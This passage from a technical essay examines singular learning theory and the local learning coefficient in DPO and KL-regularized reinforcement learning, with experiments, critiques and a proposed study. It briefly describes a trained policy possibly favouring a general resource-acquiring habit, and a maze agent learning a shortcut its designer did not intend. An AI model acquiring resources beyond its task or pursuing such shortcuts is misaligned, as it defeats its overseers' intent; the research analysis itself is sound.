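averaged over the samples. Fan shows that this fits the network to π* by minimizing KL(π*‖π_w), and describes the method as equivalent to KL-regularized reinforcement learning at the level of the target distribution. That equivalence concerns which distribution the network should approximate, rather than the volume of weights that approximate it well.

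### How DPO compares

DPO can share this learning coefficient if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same reward r. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that some reward fits the preferences if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every triangle of responses. In the three-response example, the log-odds are 1 for B over A, 1 for C over B and −2 for A over C, which add up to zero. The target π* then minimizes the expected DPO loss.

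The DPO loss depends on the policy only through differences in log-probability between responses. Let v(y) = log(π_w(y)/π*(y)). The margin for a pair (y₁, y₂) is wrong by β · (v(y₁) − v(y₂)). Near the optimum, the excess loss is proportional to the average square of this error, weighted by how informative each label is.

Suppose the comparisons link every response to every other, directly or through a chain of intermediate responses. If all the margins are right, v must be the same for every response, and it must be zero because the probabilities add up to one. If the margins are slightly wrong, their squared errors limit how far the policy can be from π*. The excess DPO loss is then within constant factors of KL(π*‖π_w) near the optimum, so DPO has the same λ as maximum likelihood and KL-regularized reinforcement learning.

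If the comparisons leave some responses unlinked, the policy can change the probabilities of those responses without affecting the loss. The near-optimal region is then at least as large as before, so λ can be lower but never higher. In the earlier three-weight policy, a and b control the preference between A and B, and c controls the probability of C. If these weights can reproduce π* and the preference between A and B depends on the prompt, the coefficients are:

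| Training loss | Near-optimal weights have a small value of | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood on samples from π* | KL(π*‖π_w) | 3/2 |
| KL-regularized reinforcement learning | β · KL(π_w‖π*) | 3/2 |
| DPO, comparisons link A, B and C | Squared errors in all the margins | 3/2 |
| DPO, nobody compares C | Squared error in the margin between A and B | 1 |

Preference datasets usually have two responses per prompt, so the last row describes the realistic case. In that case, at weights that reproduce π*, the LLC of the DPO loss is at most the LLC of the KL-regularized objective, and could be much smaller.

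Methods with the same λ can have different posteriors. In DPO, n is the number of human labels, while in reinforcement learning it is the number of sampled responses. The reinforcement learning regret also has a factor of β, which acts like an inverse temperature. If β = 0.1 and t = 1, then near the optimum n sampled responses constrain the weights about as tightly as n/10 texts drawn from π* would. For a fixed target and sample size, lowering β would therefore make the posterior over weights less concentrated, even though it makes π* more concentrated on the best responses.

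### When the network cannot reproduce the target

The equality can fail if π* is not realizable. For example, suppose a response is two tokens, each either H or T, and the reward is 1 if the tokens match and 0 if they don't. The reference policy makes all four responses equally likely. The policy being trained has one adjustable parameter, p, and chooses each token independently, with probability p of choosing H. It therefore cannot reproduce π*, which makes HH and TT equally likely and more probable than HT and TH.

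If we fit this policy to samples from π* by maximum likelihood, the best p is always 1/2. The loss is quadratic around this value, so λ = 1/2. For KL-regularized reinforcement learning, write q = p − 1/2. Near q = 0, the objective is

J ≈ 1/2 + (2 − 4β) · q² − (8β/3) · q⁴

The sign of the quadratic term depends on β, and at β = 0.5 the term disappears:

| β | Best p for reinforcement learning | λ for reinforcement learning | Best p for maximum likelihood | λ for maximum likelihood |
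|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| 0.25 | 0.021 or 0.979 | 1/2 at each | 0.5 | 1/2 |

At β = 0.5, both methods give the same policy but have different learning coefficients. At β = 0.25, reinforcement learning has two optimal policies, one that nearly always writes HH and one that nearly always writes TT. Because these are different distributions, the relatively finite variance condition fails.

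A real language model can condition on its earlier tokens, so it would do this task easily. But it is hard to check whether a model with billions of weights can reproduce π*.

Suboptimal policies pose a bigger problem, because they can exist even when π* is realizable. The free energy formula's most interesting predictions compare an optimal policy with a simpler one that has higher regret. For example, Elliott and colleagues suggest that a general habit of acquiring resources may be simpler to represent than many task-specific strategies. The posterior could then favour the habit even if it earns less reward.

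The equality of learning coefficients holds only at weights that reproduce π*. The simpler policy by definition doesn't reproduce π*, so the equality doesn't help with such comparisons. A local minimum of one divergence also need not be a local minimum of the other. Results about which shortcuts a network tends to learn when trained to imitate text therefore don't automatically transfer to KL-regularized reinforcement learning, even if both kinds of training would eventually produce the same distribution.

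### From expected regret to sampled responses

The comparison of learning coefficients concerns the expected regret G(w), which averages over all possible responses. We can define a posterior using G(w) by replacing exp(−t · n · Gₙ(w)) with exp(−t · n · G(w)). Elliott and colleagues call it the annealed posterior. It has no sampling noise, so its free energy follows directly from the volume law. If π* is realizable and positive, and the weight space and prior meet the usual conditions, this posterior concentrates according to the λ that KL-regularized reinforcement learning shares with maximum likelihood.

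Elliott and colleagues estimate the LLC by sampling approximately from the annealed posterior. They take noisy steps through weight space and draw new trajectories from the current policy at each step. The same approach could in principle estimate the LLC of the KL-regularized regret.

With a fixed set of sampled responses, the noise in Gₙ matters again. Suppose we estimate the KL-regularized regret by importance sampling from a policy that gives every response a positive probability. Each response y contributes its importance weight times β · log(π_w(y)/π*(y)). Near π*, the logarithm is about u − 1, where u is again π_w(y)/π*(y). The average squared contribution is therefore at most a constant times the average of (u − 1)², and so at most a constant times the regret.

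This is the relatively finite variance condition. Elliott and colleagues already use a version of it for local minima that aren't global, and they note that it is needed when individual terms can be negative. Extending their theorem to the KL penalty therefore looks plausible. But their proof assumes that the cost doesn't change with the weights, and no published proof appears to drop that assumption. How the posterior concentrates with sampled data remains unproved for the KL-regularized objective.

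A further obstacle is that the data are not independent, as in online DPO, because each policy in a training run depends on the responses sampled from earlier policies. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning the model shapes its own data distribution, and call for the theory to build on Bayesian statistics for data that are not independent draws from one distribution.

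Reward-weighted fine-tuning avoids both obstacles. It can draw all its responses independently from the reference policy, and its loss is an average over those responses with weights exp(r(y)/β) that don't depend on w. If π* is realizable and the weights are bounded, the same calculation shows that the loss has relatively finite variance. The existing theory of Gibbs posteriors should then apply, under the usual conditions on the prior and the network. The learning coefficient is the same as that of KL-regularized reinforcement learning at π*.

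The drawback of this method is that its samples cover π* poorly when π* is far from the reference policy, because the responses that matter most rarely appear. Fan argues that methods of this kind practically always need supervised training first, to make good responses common enough to sample. In Fan's experiments on Qwen3 models, methods with equally fine-grained learning signals made nearly identical updates when the samples covered the target well, but their updates diverged when coverage was poor.

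## Do trained networks behave as the theory predicts?

Singular learning theory describes a posterior over weights, but developers train networks by gradient descent, which moves from one setting of the weights to another. The two Bayesian results about preference training don't show that gradient descent behaves like sampling from that posterior. The formula for π* is the same whatever algorithm is used to approximate it, and DPO optimizes for a single best setting of the weights instead of sampling from a posterior. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether trained networks end up where the posterior concentrates.

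### How gradient descent differs from the posterior

The small network gives response A a probability of σ(ab). If A and B are equally common, the best weights are those with a or b equal to zero, which form a cross. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with one response per step changes a to a − ηgb and b to b − ηga. Here η is the learning rate, and the error g is σ(ab) − 1 if the response was A and σ(ab) if it was B. Each step therefore multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²g².

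If the algorithm averages the error over a very large dataset and takes tiny steps, a² − b² hardly changes during training. A run that starts at (2, 1), where a² − b² = 3, ends near (1.73, 0), and a run that starts at (1, 2) ends near (0, 1.73). The posterior, which doesn't depend on a starting point, covers the whole cross and is densest near the centre, where the band of low-loss weights is widest.

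With one response per step, the error near the optimum is about ±½. At η = 0.01, a² − b² halves roughly every 28,000 steps, so the noise in SGD moves the weights towards the centre of the cross, which is the most singular point in this example. Given enough steps, it moves both weights arbitrarily close to zero, whereas the posterior for 10,000 responses still covers the arms of the cross. The speed of the drift also depends on the learning rate and the batch size, and neither appears in the posterior.

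There is some evidence of rough agreement in larger networks. Chris Mingard and colleagues (2021) compared how often SGD arrives at a given set of predictions with an estimate of their posterior probability, and found a strong correlation. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) cite this as partial support for treating SGD and Bayesian sampling alike, but call the correspondence "a hypothesis rather than a theorem". The comparison also covered only predictions, and the LLC can differ between weight settings that produce the same predictions.

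In *Almost Bayesian* (2025), Max Hennick and Stijn De Baerdemacker model SGD as diffusion through a fractal landscape. They conclude that it resembles a Bayesian sampler modified to account for how easily training can reach each region. If they are right, the loss and the LLC alone don't determine where training ends. Elliott and colleagues leave open how SGD relates to the Bayesian posterior in reinforcement learning. They use the posterior to predict SGD's behavior, then test those predictions.

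### Estimating the LLC

Testing the theory requires measuring the LLC of a trained network. Lau and colleagues do this by letting the weights wander around a checkpoint w*, a saved copy of the weights from training, and recording how much the loss rises:

λ̂(w*) = n · t · [ average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*) ]

The average is over weights drawn from a density proportional to

exp( −n · t · Lₙ(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖² )

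The first term in the exponent comes from the tempered posterior, and the second keeps the weights near the checkpoint, with localization strength γ.

This works because the volume law with k = 1 gives the excess loss ε of a random draw a density proportional to ε^(λ−1) · exp(−n · t · ε). The mean of ε is then λ/(n · t), so multiplying it by n · t gives λ. Watanabe proved that setting t = 1/log n gives the correct λ as n grows.

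Researchers draw the weights using Langevin sampling. Each step moves the weights slightly towards higher density, much like a step of gradient descent, and then adds random noise of a matching size. Computing the gradient on the full dataset takes too long for large networks, so Lau and colleagues use small random batches, but the method then loses its formal guarantee of sampling from the right distribution.

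Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, checked how much the shortcut matters. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the estimates agreed with those from a slower method that uses the full gradient, for datasets of 100 to 100,000 points. They then built random deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, and the estimates matched the theoretical values. This comparison is slightly indirect, because the theory gives the lowest coefficient among all the best weights, while the estimates came from one randomly chosen optimum. No comparable check exists for a language model, because nobody knows its true coefficient.

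A bad choice of settings can make the estimate meaningless. Elliott and colleagues describe several ways this happened in reinforcement learning:

- If the localization is weak, n · t is high and the learning rate is low, the sampler can train the network. It finds weights better than the checkpoint, which pushes the estimate down and can make it negative.
- If the localization is weak, n · t is low and the learning rate is high, the weights wander off to policies that are no better than generic ones. This is worse for regret than for the usual loss in supervised learning, because regret has a ceiling and so carries little information about very bad policies.
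- If the localization is strong and n · t is low, the weights hardly move, and noise swamps the tiny rise in regret.

The localization also affects estimates that look healthy. Suppose that, along one direction in weight space, the excess loss is c · a²/2, where a is the distance from the checkpoint. This direction should add 1/2 to the LLC, but the estimator gives it

½ · n · t · c / (n · t · c + γ)

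Elliott and colleagues used n · t = 1,000 and γ = 200. At these settings, a direction with c = 0.2 contributes half its proper value, and flatter directions contribute less. The estimate is in effect a count of the directions that are steep enough to register at the chosen settings. Comparing checkpoints at the same settings is therefore safer than treating any single estimate as the true λ.

### The gridworld experiment

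Elliott and colleagues tested their theory on an agent that moves a mouse through a maze to find cheese. The maze is a 13 × 13 grid with a wall around the edge, which leaves 11 × 11 open cells. The mouse starts in one cell, the cheese is in another, and the agent can move the mouse up, down, left or right. Reaching the cheese ends the episode with a reward of 1, which shrinks by a constant factor for each extra step the mouse takes. The agent is a network with 15 convolutional layers that sees the whole grid.

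They trained it with REINFORCE on its own episodes, without a KL penalty or a reference policy. There are only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, so they could calculate the regret exactly instead of estimating it from samples.

What the agent learns depends on the share of episodes in which the cheese appears at a random location instead of in the top-left corner, and on the discount factor, which shrinks the reward at each step. In the main experiment, Elliott and colleagues used a random location in 60% of episodes and a discount factor of 0.98, because this combination gave the highest proportion of runs with two clear transitions.

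They trained 25 networks from different random seeds and estimated the LLC at six checkpoints in each phase:

| Phase | What the agent does | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation across estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it lies on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
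| 3 | Heads straight for the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

Regret stayed roughly level within each phase, then dropped quickly between phases as the LLC estimate jumped. Elliott and colleagues call this pattern "opposing staircases". It matches their two predictions, that training should move between plateaus and that the LLC should rise at each transition. It also illustrates their concern about alignment. In one run, an agent stopped after 2,000 training steps would have headed for the corner even if its designer wanted it to seek the cheese.

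The estimates are less reliable as values of λ. The estimator multiplies the average rise in regret by n · t = 1,000, so an estimate of 329 means that the sampled policies had about 0.33 more regret than the checkpoint. No episode can earn more than 1, so the sampled policies had lost at least about a third of the available reward. The estimates show that the later policies were more fragile under perturbations of a fixed strength, which is related to having a higher λ but isn't the same, because λ concerns the limit of very small increases in regret.

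The timing of the transitions offers a harder test. Instead of calculating the crossover from the free energy formula, Elliott and colleagues fitted a straight-line formula to the observed times of the transition from phase 1 to phase 2:

steps ≈ −180 + 688 · (share of random locations) + 15.1 · (effective horizon)

The effective horizon is 1/(1 − discount factor), or 50 in the main experiment, which gives about 990 steps. The fit is good, with errors of at most 9.1%. The effect of the horizon agrees with the theory, because an agent with a longer horizon loses less by taking a roundabout path and so gains less by leaving phase 1.

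Making the cheese's location more random seems to have the opposite effect from what the theory predicts. Elliott and colleagues say that it gives the agent a greater incentive to leave phase 1, which should make the transition earlier if the gap in λ stays the same. In the fitted formula, the transition comes later. The posterior may not be a good guide to timing here, or the gap in λ measured at these settings may depend on where the cheese appears.

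In the second half of phase 3, the LLC estimate gradually fell in every run, although the policy and its regret barely changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as SGD moving to simpler representations of the same policy. The posterior would favour such a move, but the estimate could also fall because the logits grew, with no change in how the network finds the cheese. Without a KL penalty, training can keep improving the policy slightly by enlarging its logits, and as they grow, a perturbation of the same size changes the policy less. Adding a KL penalty would help to separate the two explanations.

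### Stages in supervised learning

The gridworld study follows earlier work on supervised learning, where the theory needs fewer modifications. Zhongtian Chen and colleagues (2023) studied a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. When the network has two hidden dimensions, its learned features form the corners of regular polygons. They sampled from the posterior at increasing sample sizes and also trained the network with SGD. Both processes moved from high-loss, low-complexity solutions to low-loss, high-complexity ones, and produced the same polygons. This evidence is unusually direct because it compares SGD with the posterior itself. Chen and colleagues proposed that a sudden transition in training has a matching jump in the posterior at some sample size, called its Bayesian antecedent.

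Jesse Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tracked the LLC while training a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on ordinary text for 50,000 steps. The network had 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads each. They used the LLC curve to divide training into stages and found that the stages matched changes in what the network could do. The network first learned which tokens tend to follow which, then longer common phrases, and later an "induction circuit", which continues a repeated phrase by looking up what followed it the first time.

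Liam Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. With an intermediate number of training tasks, the transformers first learned a method that works on new tasks, and later replaced it with one specialized to the tasks they had seen. The specialized solution had a lower loss and a higher LLC, so the free energy formula predicts that it would be learned second.

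An LLC that rises as the loss falls is weak evidence by itself, since many measures of complexity would do the same. Critics have also said that almost any test for large changes would detect the stages in a small transformer. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who worked on all of these studies, answered that he had also used the free energy formula in 2023 to predict that the LLC would fall during some stages while the loss stayed nearly constant. The researchers found one such stage in the language model and two in regression transformers. This prediction is more distinctive because these stages are hard to see in the loss curve.

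### Steering training with the LLC

If the theory explains what networks learn, changing the LLC of a solution should change how often training finds it. Wang and Murfet tested this by adjusting the training data. They measured susceptibilities, which describe how a quantity such as the LLC would change if one training example were given slightly more weight.

**The induction circuit.** Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit in the 3-million-weight transformer. They then retrained the model with those tokens' losses multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4, using four random seeds for each factor. The circuit hardly formed with a factor of 0, but it formed sooner and became stronger with factors of 2 and 4. Models trained with the normal factor of 1 had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with a factor of 4 often had three.

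The result shows that the measurement picks out relevant data. It is weaker evidence about the posterior, because most theories of learning would predict that a network learns less about repeated phrases if training ignores them.

**Two ways to check parentheses.** The second experiment is closer to the problem of shortcuts in preference training. Transformers learned to classify strings of parentheses as correctly nested or not. The training data left out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but is wrongly nested, such as "))((". A network could therefore fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the counts. Testing a network on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because only a network that checks the nesting will reject them.

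Wang and Murfet looked for strings that would raise the LLC of one rule more than that of the other. "Almost nested" strings would be correct except for extra closing parentheses at the end, and were meant to make the nesting rule more complex. "Almost equal" strings have nearly equal counts and were meant to do the same to the counting rule. Both rules classify all of these strings correctly, so adding them doesn't reward either rule directly. The researchers trained 100 new networks on each version of the data:

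| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings | Effect on the LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.004 | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting, as predicted |
| More "almost equal" strings | 0.497 | Fell for both, and most for nesting, instead of rising for counting |

With more "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned to count. This is the best evidence so far that the LLC can help choose between solutions with the same training loss. The other intervention also moved the networks in the intended direction, but the prediction about its mechanism was wrong. Wang and Murfet suggest that their method is accurate only for very small changes to the data, and the changes they made were not small.

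The results on the original data also limit how literally we can take the posterior as a description of training. At equal loss, the log-odds between two solutions are roughly the gap in λ times log n. If about 31% of the networks learned nesting, the log-odds in favour of counting were 0.8. With 10,000 examples, that corresponds to a gap in λ of only 0.09, ignoring the bounded terms. A gap of 1 would make the odds 10,000 to 1 in favour of counting. Unless the two rules have nearly equal LLCs, the LLC affects SGD much less than it affects the posterior.

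### Does a low LLC mean a simple solution?

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse argues that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalize well from limited data. Networks can represent many functions that fit the training data but fail elsewhere, so to generalize well they must favour simple functions. The theory shows that the posterior favours weights with a low LLC, but those weights don't necessarily implement a simple function. Whether they do depends on the map from weights to functions, which the general theorems don't specify.

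Skalse illustrates this with a polynomial that has 15 weights:

θ₁ + θ₂θ₃ · x + θ₄θ₅θ₆ · x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀ · x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅ · x⁴

The x⁴ example doesn't quite support the argument that a learner would prefer x⁴ to simpler functions because many changes to the weights leave it unchanged. If the inputs vary enough to determine all five coefficients, Watanabe's rules for separate weights imply that each coefficient contributes 1/2 to λ, whether or not its true value is zero, so every polynomial has λ = 5/2. The polynomials differ only in multiplicity, which slightly favours the constant function 1 over x⁴.

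The general objection still holds, because other models do have the property Skalse describes. One is Lau and colleagues' own example, in which a huge lookup table has a lower coefficient than the identity function.

Murfet replied by accepting the main point, that the LLC measures how hard it is to represent a distribution with a particular model's weights, not how complex the distribution itself is. In his view, the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more weights than data can generalize at all, if the infinite-data limit is relevant and SGD resembles the posterior. But it is far from explaining why neural networks in particular do well on natural data. He sees its present value in studying transitions and internal structure. Skalse agreed that it may help there, and said that a low LLC almost certainly does go with simplicity in neural networks, although the theorems don't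 prove it.

For preference training, we therefore have to measure the LLCs of "longer is better" and a good judgement of quality in the network concerned, rather than rely on intuition about whether the first is lower.

Skalse, who worked with Mingard on the comparison of stochastic gradient descent with Bayesian sampling, considers the two similar enough that the Bayesian assumption isn't a serious problem. Skalse objects more to the theory's use of the infinite-data limit, where older theories already explain why learning succeeds.

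### Too many weights and too little data

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob accepts that networks learn in a roughly Bayesian way and that the theory is exact when n is large enough. But Vaintrob argues that, in the worst case, the required n grows exponentially with some power of the number of weights. The predictions also depend on exact singularities, which a small imperfection in the data or the architecture can remove.

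A model with one weight shows how this can mislead. Suppose the excess loss is a⁴ + 0.0001 · a². Very close to zero the second term dominates, so λ = 1/2 and the model is regular. At any larger scale the loss looks like a⁴, which has λ = 1/4. Without localization, the estimator would give:

| n · t | Estimated λ |
|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.25 |
| 10⁶ | 0.27 |
| 10⁸ | 0.37 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.49 |

With t = 1/log n, reaching n · t = 10⁸ takes about 2 billion data points. For smaller datasets, 0.25 describes the posterior better than the true coefficient does. This helps explain how LLC estimates can be useful even where the theorem behind them doesn't apply.

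One of Vaintrob's examples is a simplified version of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune language models by training only a product of two thin matrices. The network has to approximate a fixed matrix by such a product. The theory gives a clean answer if some of the fixed matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in different directions, are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. In real networks, the singular values tend to shrink gradually, roughly as k^(−α) with α between about 0.3 and 0.5. At α = 0.4, the thousandth value is still 6% of the first, and no gap separates the values that could be treated as zero from the rest. Vaintrob reports that the singular approximation then gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong.

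The other example is a network that learns modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. A different approximation, taken from physics, correctly predicts this network's free energy. It treats each neuron's weights as random draws from a common distribution, and no single singularity determines the result.

Vaintrob still values the experiments, including the LLC estimates, but thinks they support a broader statistical physics of learning rather than singular learning theory specifically. Elliott and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They say it is hard to tell from theory whether the neglected terms are small enough to ignore, so they treat the question as empirical. That is fair for a maze, where someone has run the experiment, but nobody seems to have run it for preference-trained language models.

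### The missing measurement

No published study appears to report the LLC of a language model during DPO or RLHF, but some groups are close to doing so. LOGML's *Singular learning theory for LLM interpretability and alignment* proposes fine-tuning models with different safety techniques, tracking the LLC, and checking whether it relates to how easily people can jailbreak them. Timaeus, the nonprofit where Murfet and several of Elliott's co-authors work, has uploaded what its name indicates is a Pythia model with 1 billion weights, trained with GRPO on a sentiment task, but the upload includes no LLC results.

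Murfet has suggested preference training as a test of the theory. He asked a sceptic whether they would change their mind if experiments confirmed nontrivial claims, derived from the theory, about what instruction tuning and RLHF do to models. The sceptic said they would, if the claims notably improved predictions of how models behave.

DPO is the better place to start because its data can stay fixed. For each estimate, Elliott and colleagues ran five sampling chains of 6,000 steps with 4,800 mazes per step, a total of 144 million episodes. Generating that many responses with a language model for every checkpoint would take an enormous amount of compute. An estimate for DPO only requires computing the probabilities of existing responses.

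The experiment could adapt the training setup from *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), which trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO at β = 0.1, a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. It should omit the paper's weight decay of 0.01, which complicates the prior. The labels should be artificial, so that the best margin is finite and the loss of each solution is known.

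Suppose there are two rules for choosing a response. One prefers the longer response, and the other prefers the response that follows an instruction in the prompt. The rules agree on most pairs, and each label follows the instruction rule with probability 0.9. The share of pairs on which the rules disagree sets the gap in loss, and with it the predicted crossover. If the gap in λ turned out to be 50, the predictions would be:

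| Pairs on which the rules disagree | Gap in average loss | Predicted crossover, number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.0087 | 63,600 |
| 1% | 0.0172 | 29,900 |
| 2% | 0.0338 | 14,100 |

The sample size n should be the number of independent labels, each for a new pair of responses, not the number of training steps. Researchers would train separate models on datasets of different sizes, with several seeds for each size, until the loss levels off. They would then test the models on pairs where the rules disagree. They would also have to confirm that the length rule is a local minimum of the loss. If training moves steadily from one rule to a mixture of both, there is no separate solution with an LLC to compare.

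If the prior is a Gaussian centred on the reference policy's weights, researchers should fix its width before the experiment and include each solution's distance from those weights in the predictions. They could then repeat the calculation with half and double the width to see whether the prediction depends mainly on the LLC or on the prior.

**What would count against the theory.** No training run can refute Watanabe's theorem, which is about a posterior in a limit. An experiment can refute the claim that the theorem describes trained models. To find out which step fails, researchers could repeat the experiment with a network small enough to sample the posterior as well as train with SGD:

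| Result | What it would count against |
|---|---|
| The posterior switches rules near the predicted n, but SGD doesn't | Treating SGD as a Bayesian learner |
| The posterior doesn't switch near the predicted n | Using the leading terms of the formula at these sample sizes |
| The gap in LLC changes greatly with n · t or the localization strength | Treating the estimates as learning coefficients |
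| The crossover moves with the learning rate while the data stay the same | Predicting behaviour from the loss and the LLC alone |

To support the theory, an experiment would need to show both that the LLC rises as the DPO loss falls and that the crossover comes later, by about the predicted factor, when the rules disagree less often. In the table, cutting the disagreement rate from 2% to 0.5% delays the crossover by a factor of 4.5.

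For RLHF, the loss would be the KL-regularized regret, and n would be the number of sampled responses. A first test could use a model with so few possible responses that researchers can calculate π* exactly. At weights that reproduce π*, the LLC of the regret should equal the LLC of the ordinary loss on samples from π*. Researchers would divide the regret by β to compare the estimates at the same scale. If the estimates still disagreed as n · t increased, either the estimator would be unreliable for this loss or the network would not have reached π*.
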